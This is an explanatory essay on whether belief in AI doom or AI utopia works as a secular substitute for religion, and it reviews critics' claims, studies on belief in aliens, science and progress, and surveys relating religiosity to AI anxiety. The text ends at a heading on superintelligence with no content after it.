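# Does belief in AI existential risk replace religion or meet psychological needs? The evidence

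## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Some people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to wipe out humanity. Others, and sometimes the same people, expect it to end scarcity, disease and death. AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers disagree about how large that risk is. Separately, critics often say that people who believe in the risk, and the optimists too, have found a substitute for religion, or that their beliefs about AI help them cope with death and a lack of meaning.

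That is a claim about psychology, so surveys and experiments can test it, provided that the critics settle on one meaning. Usually they don't.

### What the critics claim

The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, describes a technology culture with its own deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. The damnation is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. In it, a future superintelligence (an AI far beyond any human mind) tortures for ever anyone who heard of it and did not help to build it, because it could have done more good if it had existed sooner. Epstein calls this "AI hell". To explain why a forum full of atheists would come up with hell, he argues that humans evolved religious patterns to deal with anxiety about life, death and the future, and that they find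 it comforting to feel in charge of their own destiny.

In 2023 the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Torres, these movements share a faith that AI will help humanity re-engineer itself and colonise the universe. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres describes the bundle as a "secular religion" that has shaped all the major AI companies. Torres includes two opposing camps in it, the "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and the "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible.

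Torres writes about religion more than Gebru does. Their joint paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, makes an argument about the history of ideas, tracing the drive towards human-level AI back to eugenics. The psychological claim comes from Torres, whom The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes on twentieth-century atheists whose lives "lacked the meaning" that traditional religion provides.

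Another argument is that belief in AI fills a "God-shaped hole". Mind Matters' *High Tech Wizards Are Trying To Create a God* (2024) paraphrases the mathematician Blaise Pascal as saying that every heart contains a God-shaped vacuum, and counts "the AI cult" among the religions that try to fill it. Aleteia's *Why the ideology of AI looks so much like religion* (2026) makes a similar argument using the philosopher Charles Taylor, who described the modern self as sealed off from any meaning outside it. It argues that the longing for such meaning outlasts faith and "necessarily" finds new forms, such as hope for the Singularity (when machines overtake human intelligence) and for uploading one's mind to a computer. That may be true, but most unbelievers have not taken up AI prophecy, and the argument doesn't explain why some of them choose it over politics or football.

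### Three claims that need different evidence

Pull these arguments apart and there are three claims inside them:

1. Belief in AI doom or AI utopia resembles religion in its content.
2. People come to hold the belief because of an unmet need.
3. Holding the belief satisfies that need.

Only the claims about need and satisfaction are psychological hypotheses. The resemblance claim is about how similar two sets of ideas are, so a scholar could settle it from texts alone, without studying believers. Evidence for resemblance is therefore not evidence that anyone had a need or that the belief met it.

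The phrase "secular religion" makes it easy to slide from one claim to another. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", hoped in 1904 that it would become a religious tenet of the future. He meant this as a recommendation, since he wanted science to guide government and sex as religion had. Torres uses the phrase as an accusation. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, wants to use it in her essay in The Immanent Frame as a "guidepost" to the places where people put their hopes for a better future. None of these uses shows what any particular believer lacked.

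Resemblances between ideas about AI and religion are easy to find. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) list several, matching the Singularity to the end times, superintelligence to God, a prompt to a prayer and digital immortality to eternal life. They collected 2,051 texts from six Reddit forums by searching for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI", used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual statements, and grouped these into broader themes. They take the posters' religious language as confirmation that the religious framing arose organically. That seems too generous, since many of the search terms selected for such language. The method can't show how common this talk is among people who discuss AI, and it doesn't measure the posters' needs.

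Ideas can also resemble each other because one descends from the other. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan finds parallels between late medieval theology and the AI debate. Theologians worried about an all-powerful God whom no moral rule could bind. They distinguished what God could do from what God had ordained, much as AI researchers distinguish a superintelligence that might do anything from one "aligned" with human values. Moynihan explains these parallels as inheritance, since each generation works with concepts from earlier ones, and in Europe many of those concepts came from Christianity. Someone can absorb such a concept without having a psychological need for it.

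Moynihan does write of "theological needs", but he means expectations that religions instilled and then failed to fulfil, whereas Aleteia's author means a permanent feature of human nature. Moynihan also thinks the resemblance is limited, because a religious apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends it and leaves a physical cosmos with nobody left to value anything. He stresses that the idea's religious origins do not show that AI risk is unreal.

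According to the need claim, a person first lacks something, and that lack makes them more likely to take up the belief. Torres fits this pattern by their own account, having left the evangelical faith of their childhood and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". This first-hand account deserves some weight, but it covers only one life, and Torres now describes that life as a self-declared apostate from the movement. Transhumanism also gave Torres a hope of transcending the body rather than an expectation of doom. The obvious rival explanation is that a person came across an argument about AI and found it convincing, rightly or wrongly.

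The critics mostly argue for the satisfaction claim by analogy. Russell P. Johnson, a scholar of religion, observes in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that some Christians find talk of the end times reassuring because it testifies to God's power and they are on the side of the one who can destroy the world. Johnson sees something similar in AI doomsaying. The analogy best fits a developer who expects to end up in control of the AI, but it fits poorly for someone who expects the AI to kill everybody, believers included, and Johnson offers no data on how such people feel. Epstein's main example, Roko's Basilisk, is even evidence against the claim, since LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of it and said it had psychologically damaged some readers.

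Someone may join a movement out of loneliness and stay lonely. Someone else may join because of the arguments and also find friends and a purpose there. So a study finding that people who work on AI risk have an unusually strong sense of purpose would support the satisfaction claim, but it would not be evidence for or against the need claim.

### Doom, utopia and unease

"Belief about AI" is also too vague to test. AI doom belief is the belief that an AI existential catastrophe is likely. People often state it as a probability, called p(doom). AI utopian belief is the belief that advanced AI will end scarcity, disease or death. AI anxiety is general unease about AI, including about jobs, privacy and loss of control. Four invented survey items show how these differ.

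| Survey item | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|
| "How probable is it that AI will cause human extinction before 2100?" (0 to 100%) | AI doom belief |
| "Advanced AI will one day free people from disease and ageing." | AI utopian belief |
| "I am uneasy about employers using AI to judge my work." | AI anxiety |
| "I worry that humans will lose control of AI." | Unclear |

A translator who is losing clients to software may give the highest score on the item about employers and put the chance of extinction at 0%. A researcher may put it at 40%, use AI all day and feel no particular unease, because estimating a risk is different from feeling afraid of it. The item about losing control is especially ambiguous. One respondent may agree with it while thinking of human extinction, and another while thinking of a customer-service bot that won't transfer them to a person. If religious people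 score higher than others on that item, the result doesn't show whether they are more inclined to believe in AI doom.

An AI doom belief, in the strict sense, requires thinking that extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 5% doesn't hold that belief, but may still give up a career to work on the problem, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Concern about AI existential risk is therefore broader than AI doom belief, and findings about people who are concerned don't necessarily apply to those who think extinction is likely.

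The same person can believe that AI might bring either doom or utopia. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community (the movement that grew up around LessWrong), told Religion News Service that many advocates of AI safety think AI will be able either to kill everyone or to make people immortal and free of material want. Brennan thinks the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent optimist, expects something more like another internet. If Brennan is right, these safety advocates take both extremes more seriously than Andreessen does. This may be the most religion-like thing about them, but a questionnaire with a single scale from "pessimistic" to "optimistic" would not measure it.

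### The committed few and the many who tick a box

Brennan also describes going to parties where half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct. Some of Brennan's friends work at the AI company Anthropic, while other people they know regard Anthropic as part of the problem. In that community, beliefs about AI risk can determine where people work and whom they can comfortably have dinner with. Marking extinction as "somewhat likely" on a public survey has no such consequences.

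The critics' descriptions of prophets, sacrifices and sects fit a committed minority, sometimes a very small one. Epstein, Aleteia, Mind Matters, and Cheres and colleagues all cite Way of the Future, a church that the self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to worship an AI godhead. According to Epstein, Levandowski closed it in 2021 and announced a revival in 2023, estimating its following at a "couple thousand people".

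Outside such circles, people can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's reply to Torres, objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the ideas as holding all of them. An effective altruist (someone who tries to do good by evidence and calculation) may well accept the arguments about AI risk and reject transhumanism. The objection is even stronger for the general public, most of whom have presumably never heard of extropianism. If a survey respondent holds one of these beliefs without a wider creed, it is hard to see how that belief could serve the function of a religion.

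Findings about one group therefore don't carry over to the other. If a national survey found that people without religion were no more likely than churchgoers to expect AI doom, substitution might still operate among a few thousand people who have organised their lives around the subject. If most of those few thousand turned out to be atheists, the reason might be a confounder, a third factor such as a technical education that goes with both atheism and an interest in AI, and the finding would be weak evidence about everyone else.

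### How to read the numbers

Studies of these questions report their results mainly as correlations, regression coefficients and p-values. To illustrate all three, suppose 200 adults rate their religiosity (how religious they are) from 1 to 7 and then state their p(doom).

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the relationship between two variables follows a straight line. It ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. Suppose r between religiosity and p(doom) is −0.20. The minus sign means that more religious respondents tend to give lower probabilities of doom. Squaring r gives 0.04, which means that differences in religiosity statistically account for 4% of the variation in p(doom). The sample will still include many devout people who expect catastrophe and many atheists who don't. Some studies instead report ρ (rho), which is usually the same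 calculation applied to the rank order of people's answers, so it is less affected by the few respondents who give extreme answers such as 99%.

A regression coefficient, β (beta), describes the link between one factor and an outcome while the calculation holds other factors constant. In its standardised form it is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when the factor differs by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). With religiosity as the only factor, β equals r, −0.20. Now add age. Suppose that older respondents are more religious (r = 0.40) and give lower probabilities of doom (r = −0.40). The coefficient for religiosity becomes

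β = (−0.20 − (−0.40 × 0.40)) / (1 − 0.40²) = −0.04 / 0.84 ≈ −0.05.

Among people of the same age, religiosity makes almost no difference. Some papers also use β for the unstandardised coefficient, which is in the questionnaire's units (for example, percentage points of p(doom) per point of religiosity). Readers can't compare unstandardised coefficients across studies that use different scales.

The p-value, which is unrelated to p(doom), is the probability of getting an association at least as strong as the observed one, in either direction, if no association existed in the wider population. For r = −0.20 among 200 people it is about 0.005, well under 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The same r among 50 people gives about 0.16, which most researchers would not count as a finding. In a survey of 5,000, an r of 0.03 gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is statistically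 significant, although the association accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation. A small p-value in a large survey can therefore accompany a link too weak to matter. A p-value of 0.005 also does not mean there is a 99.5% chance that religiosity and p(doom) are related, let alone that one affects the other.

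## How a secular belief could take the place of religion

The religious-substitution hypothesis is that people without religion take up a secular belief because it does for them what religion does for others. Discussing belief in aliens, the psychologist Clay Routledge suggested to Refinery29 (2017) that people who leave traditional religion may not be becoming more secular, but switching to "other types of religious-like beliefs". The closest precedents are studies of belief in aliens, science and human progress, none of which measured belief in AI doom or an AI utopia. They can show whether some secular belief can take the place of religion, but they leave open whether beliefs about AI do.

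The mechanism has five steps, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

| Step | Evidence for any belief at all |
|---|---|
| 1. Religion meets a need, such as the need for meaning or order. | Fairly good, though much of it is correlational |
| 2. A person lacks religion or loses it. | Surveys count such people, using rough categories |
| 3. The need remains unmet. | Weak; experimenters have mostly created a need instead of finding one in nonreligious people |
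| 4. The person adopts a secular belief with similar features. | Short experiments in which a threat strengthens a secular belief |
| 5. The belief eases the need. | Few direct tests, with mixed results |

### Aliens and the search for meaning

*We are not alone* (Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance, 2017) proposed that belief in alien visitors makes people feel part of a larger cosmic drama without having to believe in God. Atheists who reject the supernatural can still believe in flying saucers, because these are supposed to be machines.

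The first experiment tested this by trying to create a need for meaning in 274 American students. Some read an essay arguing that human life is meaningless and cosmically insignificant, and the rest read one about the limitations of computers. Everyone then rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 9: that intelligent life exists on other planets, that UFOs are real, and that the government is hiding information about aliens. The average was 4.71 after the essay on meaninglessness and 3.96 after the one on computers, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.005). So a threat to meaning can slightly strengthen such beliefs within minutes. The experiment did not compare religious with nonreligious students, so by itself it provides little evidence on whether these beliefs substitute for religion.

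In a survey of 537 students, the more religious tended to believe less in aliens (r = −0.27). On a nine-point scale of that belief, the 463 Christians averaged 4.74, the 38 atheists 5.61 and the 36 agnostics 5.96.

Routledge and colleagues then surveyed two more groups, of 129 and 206 students, to test a chain of links. Less religious students would find less meaning in their lives, students with less meaning would search harder for it, and students who searched harder would believe more in aliens. Meaning is here a mediator, a factor through which one thing affects another. Multiplying the coefficients of the three links gives the size of the whole chain. In the group of 129 it was

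0.33 × (−0.43) × 0.35 ≈ −0.05.

Each extra point of religiosity on a six-point scale therefore goes with 0.05 points less belief in aliens by way of meaning. On the nine-point belief scale, that amounts to a quarter of a point between the least and most religious students possible, with the least religious scoring higher. In the group of 206, who answered a stricter questionnaire about alien visits and cover-ups, the corresponding figure was −0.02 on a seven-point scale. Both results were statistically significant, but the chain makes up only about an eighth of the overall link between religiosity and belief in aliens. Routledge and colleagues describe their effects as relatively small.

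Two other results from these surveys fit the substitution idea less well. Religiosity had almost no correlation with the search for meaning (r = −0.07 and −0.03). Less religious students reported less meaning in their lives but were hardly more likely to be looking for it, as they should have been if people still need meaning without religion. Belief in miracles, demonic possession and signs from God was also unrelated to belief in aliens (r = 0.05). Routledge and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of belief are distinct. But if belief in aliens replaces belief in the supernatural, people who don't believe in miracles should be more likely to believe in aliens.

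Gender may also explain part of the pattern. The men in these samples tended to be less religious and to believe more in aliens, and the published path model does not include gender.

Routledge and colleagues also limit the theory to beliefs that require a leap of faith, and they exclude scientific curiosity about life elsewhere (although one of their three statements is about exactly that). Beliefs about AI also vary in whether they require such a leap. A finding about people who think the government is hiding aliens may apply to someone who expects a machine god to judge humanity, but it is much less clear that it applies to someone who has read the technical arguments about AI risk and thinks they are sound.

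### Science and progress under threat

Belief in science is a harder case for the theory, because science gives people no assurance about their place in the universe. In *Scientific faith*, Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013) wrote a ten-item scale with statements such as "The scientific method is the only reliable path to knowledge." High scorers regard science as superior to every other guide to reality, which is a stronger belief than trust in scientists.

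Farias and colleagues gave the scale to 52 rowers 35 to 45 minutes before a race and to 48 rowers at a training session. The rowers about to race averaged 4.03 out of 6 and those in training 3.54, a gap of 0.57 standard deviations. The researchers did not randomly assign rowers to the two groups, so the groups may have differed beforehand.

A second experiment did use random assignment, with 60 staff and students at two British universities. It used mortality salience, a procedure that reminds people of their own death and measures what changes. Participants who wrote about their own death averaged 3.94 on belief in science, against 3.41 for those who wrote about dental pain (p = 0.024). Belief that genes and environment determine behaviour was also somewhat higher in the death group, 3.44 against 3.19, but not significantly. Farias and colleagues had predicted that only belief in science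 would rise. They report no test of whether the two gaps differed, and with 60 people such a test would probably have been inconclusive.

Nearly everyone in the second experiment was secular. Without a religious group for comparison, the experiment can't show whether science played the role for these people that God plays for believers, or whether a reminder of death makes everyone keener on science.

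Farias and colleagues also point out that a person can have confidence in science and be deeply pessimistic about the future. They suggest that science may comfort people by making sense of the world, even if the order it reveals isn't a moral one. If so, a gloomy belief could in principle be comforting too, though they did not test one. The hypothesis can apply to belief in AI doom only if gloomy beliefs can comfort people.

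Belief in progress, by contrast, is hopeful by definition. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four studies of how feeling a lack of control affects this belief. They draw on the idea of compensatory control, which holds that people turn to an ordered account of the world when they feel less in control. Belief in God can provide such an account, and perhaps belief in progress can too.

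In one experiment, 36 participants, mostly young women, recalled a recent event that they either had or hadn't been able to control. They then read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Those who had recalled a lack of control rated the essay's author lower, at 4.42 out of 9, compared with 5.63 for the others. To test whether a bad mood would have made them rate any critic lower, Rutjens and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 155 people, in which half read an essay attacking the Dutch railways instead. Thinking about an uncontrollable future lowered ratings of the critic of progress but did not affect ratings of the critic of the railways.

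Rutjens and colleagues also compared 25 students on a European flight with 18 on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more in progress, averaging 4.13 on a seven-point scale against 3.41 on campus. Their religious belief was no higher, and all 43 students called themselves nonreligious. Rutjens sees this as indirect support for the view that belief in progress replaces religion. That is possible, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, since some of the passengers were presumably going on holiday.

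In one task, 43 participants drew lines on blank graphs to show how they expected the world to change. Those who had recalled a lack of control drew moral progress up to 2020 as an average rise of 7.55 mm, out of a possible 18 or so, compared with 0.67 mm for the others.

These studies were small, used mostly students, and measured agreement with an idea that participants already knew. No participant adopted a new belief system, let alone reorganised their life around one. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* also lists other things that researchers have reported to increase when people lose control, including belief in God, belief in intelligent design, conspiracy theories, superstition and stereotyping. A need that can lead to any of these doesn't explain why someone would come to believe in AI existential risk in particular.

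*Step by step*, a review by Rutjens and colleagues, argues that perceiving order can be enough to make up for a lack of control, even when no God or government provides that order. This further widens the range of possible substitutes.

### Whether the belief brings relief

A substitute for religion has to ease a psychological need as well as attract people who have it. Routledge and colleagues left the question of whether belief eases the need to future research, as did Farias and colleagues. *Yes we can* (2010), the journal version of Rutjens's chapter, claims in its abstract that belief in progress "helps to alleviate the aversive experience of low levels of control". But the four studies measured belief after a loss of control, and none measured whether believing made anyone feel better.

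An earlier paper, *Things will get better* (2009), comes closer. In it, Rutjens and colleagues use three experiments to argue that belief in progress buffers people against worries about death. Farias and Newheiser later tested belief in God and belief in science directly, and found that bringing either to mind did not reduce acute stress, according to PsyPost's *Reflecting on religious and scientific beliefs does not appear to buffer against stress*. They suggested that religious practices and social support may be what helps, or that faith helps with chronic everyday stress instead.

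If the benefit comes from practices and company, reading about AI doom alone would help little. A person who joined a group working on the problem might benefit a good deal, even while doubting the group's conclusions.

Reassurance can also make people less willing to act on a problem. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014) reports four experiments in which portrayals of science as advancing rapidly made people less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways, presumably because the problem seemed to be under control. Belief in an AI utopia might well have a similar effect, but people who change careers because they fear an AI catastrophe don't behave as if they had been reassured.

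### Do nonreligious people lack anything?

One objection is that many nonreligious people seem to be fine. Van Mulukom, Turpin and colleagues (2022), in *What do non-religious non-believers believe in?*, surveyed 996 people in ten countries who had said that they did not believe in God and were not religious. Participants described in their own words the worldviews or beliefs that were particularly meaningful to them, and the researchers sorted the answers into 51 categories. Science came up in 35.1% of answers, humanism in 25.5% and critical scepticism in 17.4%, followed by natural laws, equality, kindness and care for the earth. None of the ten most common categories was specifically about AI or a technological end of history, although humanism covers faith in human progress.

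These people were not typical unbelievers, because Van Mulukom and colleagues recruited them through atheist, agnostic and other secular groups. The researchers also told them in the question that secular worldviews may provide meaning and help people cope, which invites answers of that kind. The survey dates from 2018, when few members of the public had reason to think about advanced AI. Still, it shows that secular people can describe what they live by without mentioning anything like an apocalypse.

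If any belief that matters to someone counts as a substitute for religion, no finding could count against the hypothesis. This is a problem for a critic who might reply that science and humanism are substitutes too.

*How non-religious worldviews provide solace in times of crisis* (van Mulukom, 2020) argues that these worldviews comfort unbelievers in hard times as religion comforts believers. ISSEP's *Nonreligious Worldviews and the Benefits of Existential Certainty* likewise argues that many nonreligious people handle existential challenges as well as believers do. On this view, an atheist with a settled outlook doesn't need a belief about AI to serve that purpose. Routledge and colleagues acknowledge that friends, family and personal goals also give people meaning, and doubt that belief in aliens is a major source of it for most nonreligious people.

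People may differ greatly in how much they need meaning. Routledge told the John Templeton Foundation, which partly funded the alien studies, that some people think about meaning all the time and others mostly don't care. He also found that people with a greater need for meaning tended to be more religious. This suggests that some unbelievers may have drifted away from religion because they never had much need for it. If so, they would not need another belief to take its place.

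Defenders of substitution can answer that it holds only for some people, such as those who relied on a faith and then lost it. Torres, who left evangelical Christianity and found transhumanism, would be an example. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim much narrower and harder to detect. Suppose substitution holds for one nonreligious person in ten, and belief in AI doom is 20 percentage points more common among them than among other nonreligious people. This would raise the average for all nonreligious people by only two points, which is too little for most surveys to detect.

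Survey categories also complicate the evidence, because people with no religious affiliation can still hold religious beliefs, as Pew Research Center's *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025) reports. According to The Humanist's *Digging into Pew Research Center's Latest Survey on Religious Nones*, 92% of unaffiliated adults in Brazil believe in God, compared with 10% in Sweden. Even in Sweden, only about half of unaffiliated adults reject God, an afterlife and anything spiritual beyond the natural world. Comparing churchgoers with people who tick "no religion" therefore counts many believers as nonbelievers.

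### What religion leaves behind

People who have lost a faith may be the most likely to replace it with a secular belief, so research on them should be especially useful. The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues have compared people who are religious now, people who used to be and people who never were. Their main paper, *Religious residue* (2021), reports three studies of 3,071, 1,626 and 31,604 people from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Former believers differed from the other two groups in how they thought, felt and behaved. For example, they were still relatively likely to volunteer. Van Tongeren calls this a "psychological middle ground", according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*.

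The volunteering result has another possible explanation. Emma Young of the British Psychological Society's Research Digest points out that being a volunteer may be a lasting part of a person's identity, whether or not they are religious. But DeWall and Van Tongeren's *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously* also found religious residue in what people prefer to buy, in three studies with 2,214 participants. *To Hell With the Devil*, a preregistered study of 925 people, found that former believers keep some negative religious beliefs.

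The residue may not require a religious past. NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Atheism by NOMIS researchers* describes a study of 3,804 people in eight fairly secular countries, in which even atheists intuitively preferred religious belief to atheism.

A former Christian who expects AI to end the world may be filling a gap left by religion (substitution) or may have kept a religious habit of expecting the world to end (residue). The two explanations predict different patterns across groups. If AI doom belief comes from leftover habits of religious thought, it should be most common among current believers, less common among former believers and least common among lifelong unbelievers. If it replaces religion, it should be most common among former believers, because current believers' needs are already met by their religion.

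### Automation and religious decline

One large study links AI with the loss of religion, but it isn't evidence that a belief about AI takes religion's place. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues argue that robots and AI make people less religious. People have long used religion for practical ends, such as curing illness or predicting the weather. When machines seem able to do these things, and even go beyond the ordinary limits of nature, people have less use for the supernatural.

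Jackson and colleagues found that, across 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, religiosity fell by about 3% per decade where industrial robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare. They found a similar difference among 110 metropolitan areas in the United States. They controlled for other explanations, such as wealth or income, in both analyses.

Jackson and colleagues also used an 11-year survey of 69,021 New Zealanders. People whose jobs scored one standard deviation above average on exposure to AI had 45% lower odds of believing in God. But the study measured exposure to AI by how important programming is in each occupation, so a web developer in 2010 would have scored high without ever using AI. The link was also much weaker when the study followed the same people over time. Among 5,542 people who took part in at least six rounds of the survey, the odds ratio for changes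 within a person was 0.98, where 1 would mean no link. Most of the difference may therefore come from what kind of person becomes a programmer.

The two remaining studies measured AI more directly. Jackson and colleagues followed 238 employees at an Indonesian manufacturing plant that was introducing AI. Employees who worked with AI more were less religious (r = −0.24), and a weaker link remained after controlling for how religious they were at the start. In an experiment, 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences and rated how far each one raised or lowered their religious conviction. Those who read about AI reported lower conviction, and the effect was concentrated among religious participants. However, asking people directly whether ChatGPT has weakened their faith is a somewhat leading question.

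Even if Jackson and colleagues are right, they have not shown that belief about AI replaces religion. In their account, technology itself weakens religion, and people don't need to believe that AI will bring extinction or utopia for this to happen. A substitute belief would also have to meet a need that remains after religion declines, but here technology takes over the practical job and the need goes away. For example, a farmer with a good weather forecast has less reason to consult a diviner.

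Substitution predicts a negative correlation between religiosity and belief in AI risk. But automation could produce the same correlation without substitution, if working with computers makes people less religious and also exposes them to more arguments about AI risk.

### Predictions for beliefs about AI

If belief in AI doom or AI utopia substitutes for religion, less religious people should be more likely to hold it. If the link is about as strong as it was for belief in aliens, the correlation with religiosity should be between −0.16 and −0.27. A survey needs roughly 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.16, so an ordinary national poll is large enough. A negative correlation would be weak evidence for substitution, because many other things could cause it. If several large surveys found no such correlation, that would count against substitution as a general explanation,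 but not against the claim that it happens in some people. Researchers would have to ask about extinction or utopia specifically. Jackson and colleagues report that religious people view automation less favourably, so general anxiety about AI might well correlate positively with religiosity.

A more telling prediction is that people who left a religion hold these beliefs more often than current believers do, and more often than people of similar age and education who never had a religion. To test this, a survey has to cover respondents' religious upbringing as well as their current beliefs.

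People who are searching for meaning should also be more likely to hold the belief, and their search should account for part of the link with religiosity. But the belief could prompt the search, since someone who concludes that humanity may have ten years left has good reason to start wondering what their life is for. A single survey could show that the two are linked but not which came first, so researchers would need to measure people's search for meaning before they encounter the arguments about AI.

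Finally, people should feel the need less after they adopt the belief. Testing this requires measuring the need before and after, and comparing believers with people who met the same arguments and weren't convinced. For AI utopian belief, it is fairly clear what relief would look like, such as less fear of death. AI doom belief is harder to test because it might give someone a purpose and also make them more afraid. These effects could cancel out on a general well-being questionnaire. A fair test would have to name the need in advance, such as the need for meaning, and check whether it falls even if fear rises.

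## Religiosity and fear of AI in the general public

Surveys of the general public mostly find either that more religious people tend to report slightly more unease about AI, or that religiosity and fear of AI are unrelated. On several other questions about AI, more religious people answer much like everyone else. These results don't fit well with the idea that fear of AI takes the place of religion, since less religious people should then fear AI more.

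That counts against the simplest version of the substitution hypothesis, but less than it may seem to, because nearly all these surveys measured anxiety about AI, not belief in existential risk. A person who dreads having a robot nurse may never have considered whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Slightly more unease among the religious

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys. One measured AI-related anxiety in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the other examined how much of a threat 411 religious Americans considered AI. Both found evidence that people who are more religious view AI more negatively.

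The Chilean survey is the better test of substitution because it covered the population as a whole. In a sample of that size, though, a correlation of only 0.06 would be statistically significant, so the link could be real but very weak. The American survey compared more devout believers with less devout ones and did not include atheists, so it can't show whether any of them have put superintelligence in the place of God.

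Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, measured how strongly religiosity is linked to concern about AI. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,330 American adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate their own religiosity and their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI, including losing a satisfying job, fake recordings in an election, phone scams, and kitten-like kindergarten robots that children come to prefer to people.

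Palm and colleagues found that each extra point of religiosity was associated with 0.08 points more concern (p < 0.001), after controlling for gender, race, education, income, party, use of AI tools and several attitudes to science and innovation. The gap between the least and most religious respondents possible is therefore about half a point (6 × 0.08) on a seven-point scale. For comparison, women were 0.27 points more concerned than men. Age is not among the factors in the published results. Some of the association with religiosity may therefore reflect age, because older Americans tend to be more religious and, according to earlier research cited by Palm and colleagues, less supportive of developing AI.

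Although more religious respondents were more concerned about AI, religiosity had no detectable link with support for its further development (−0.01) or with the view that its benefits outweigh its risks (0.01). More religious respondents expected slightly better effects on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life, but this association (0.03) was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

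This combination could simply reflect how people answer questionnaires. Some people give high ratings to almost anything. If religious respondents do this a little more often than others, they will score higher on scales of both worries and benefits, which is roughly what Palm and colleagues found.

An earlier study of Polish students had a similar result to the Chilean survey. *The Relationship between Religiosity Level and Emotional Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Kozak and Fel, 2024) compared religious, irreligious and indifferent students and found that the religious ones more often reported intense fear and anger about AI. When Fel and Kozak (2025) compared people by affiliation instead of by how religious they were, however, they found that non-believers had the most varied and most intense emotions towards AI, while Christians had moderate emotions that were slightly more positive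 than negative.

These results may be compatible, since a person can identify as Christian but be indifferent to religion in practice. A survey that counts such people as Christians will get a calmer group than one that counts only the devout. The 2025 result comes closest in this research to what substitution predicts, because non-believers reacted most strongly. But people who turn to AI doom as a new faith should show fear or dread in particular, not just a wide range of strong emotions.

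*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) interprets the popularity of religious chatbots as a sign that resistance and openness to AI can coexist in religious populations. Palm and colleagues cite research by Karataş and Cutright in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI. So whether religion is associated with a positive or negative view of AI seems to depend a good deal on what researchers ask about.

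### Why believers might be warier

The American survey in *God or the Machine?* examined three possible mediators between religiosity and seeing AI as a threat. The first was moral progressivism, since religious people may be less progressive and so less comfortable with a technology that disrupts established ways of life. The second was the belief that God created humans in his own image, which could make a thinking machine look like a counterfeit. The third was an aversion to playing God, the sense that some acts, perhaps including creating minds, are not for humans to perform. The paper concludes that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may shape the link.

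Each of these explanations starts from something religious people have, such as a doctrine or a moral objection, rather than from something nonreligious people lack, as substitution does. If an aversion to playing God explains even part of the unease, religion gives people a reason to distrust AI, and losing religion would remove that reason.

Such an objection also has little to do with belief in AI doom. Someone who thinks humans should not create minds can object to a machine that works perfectly and cures every disease, and may object to an AI utopia most of all.

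Attitudes to science offer a non-theological explanation. In Palm and colleagues' survey, people who thought science can overcome almost any problem were less concerned about AI than people who thought science replaces old problems with new ones. *Conditional Values* (2026) similarly finds that, across countries, a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the most consistent predictor of favourable judgements of AI, though the strength of the link varied by setting.

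If religious people are on average less optimistic about science, they would be warier of AI for the same reason that they might be warier of gene editing. If their religion caused this scepticism about science, the scepticism would be a mediator, and Palm and colleagues' coefficient of 0.08 would understate the full effect of religion, because they held attitudes to science constant. If a third factor, such as a rural upbringing, caused both their religiosity and their scepticism, it would be a confounder, and religion itself might have no effect on people's views of AI.

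Contact with technology could similarly make religiosity correlate with AI anxiety even if neither affects the other. Jackson and colleagues argue that exposure to automation makes people less religious, and it may also make them more relaxed about AI. Palm and colleagues did find that people who used tools such as ChatGPT were less concerned about AI.

In the United States, women tend to be more religious than men, and they have repeatedly reported more concern about AI in surveys. A raw correlation between religiosity and concern therefore partly reflects these gender differences. Palm and colleagues controlled for gender and still found a small link between religiosity and concern.

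### Superintelligence and the singularity

General surveys cover job losses and scams because those are people's main worries. A few smaller studies have covered machines that surpass humans altogether, which is much closer to AI existential risk.

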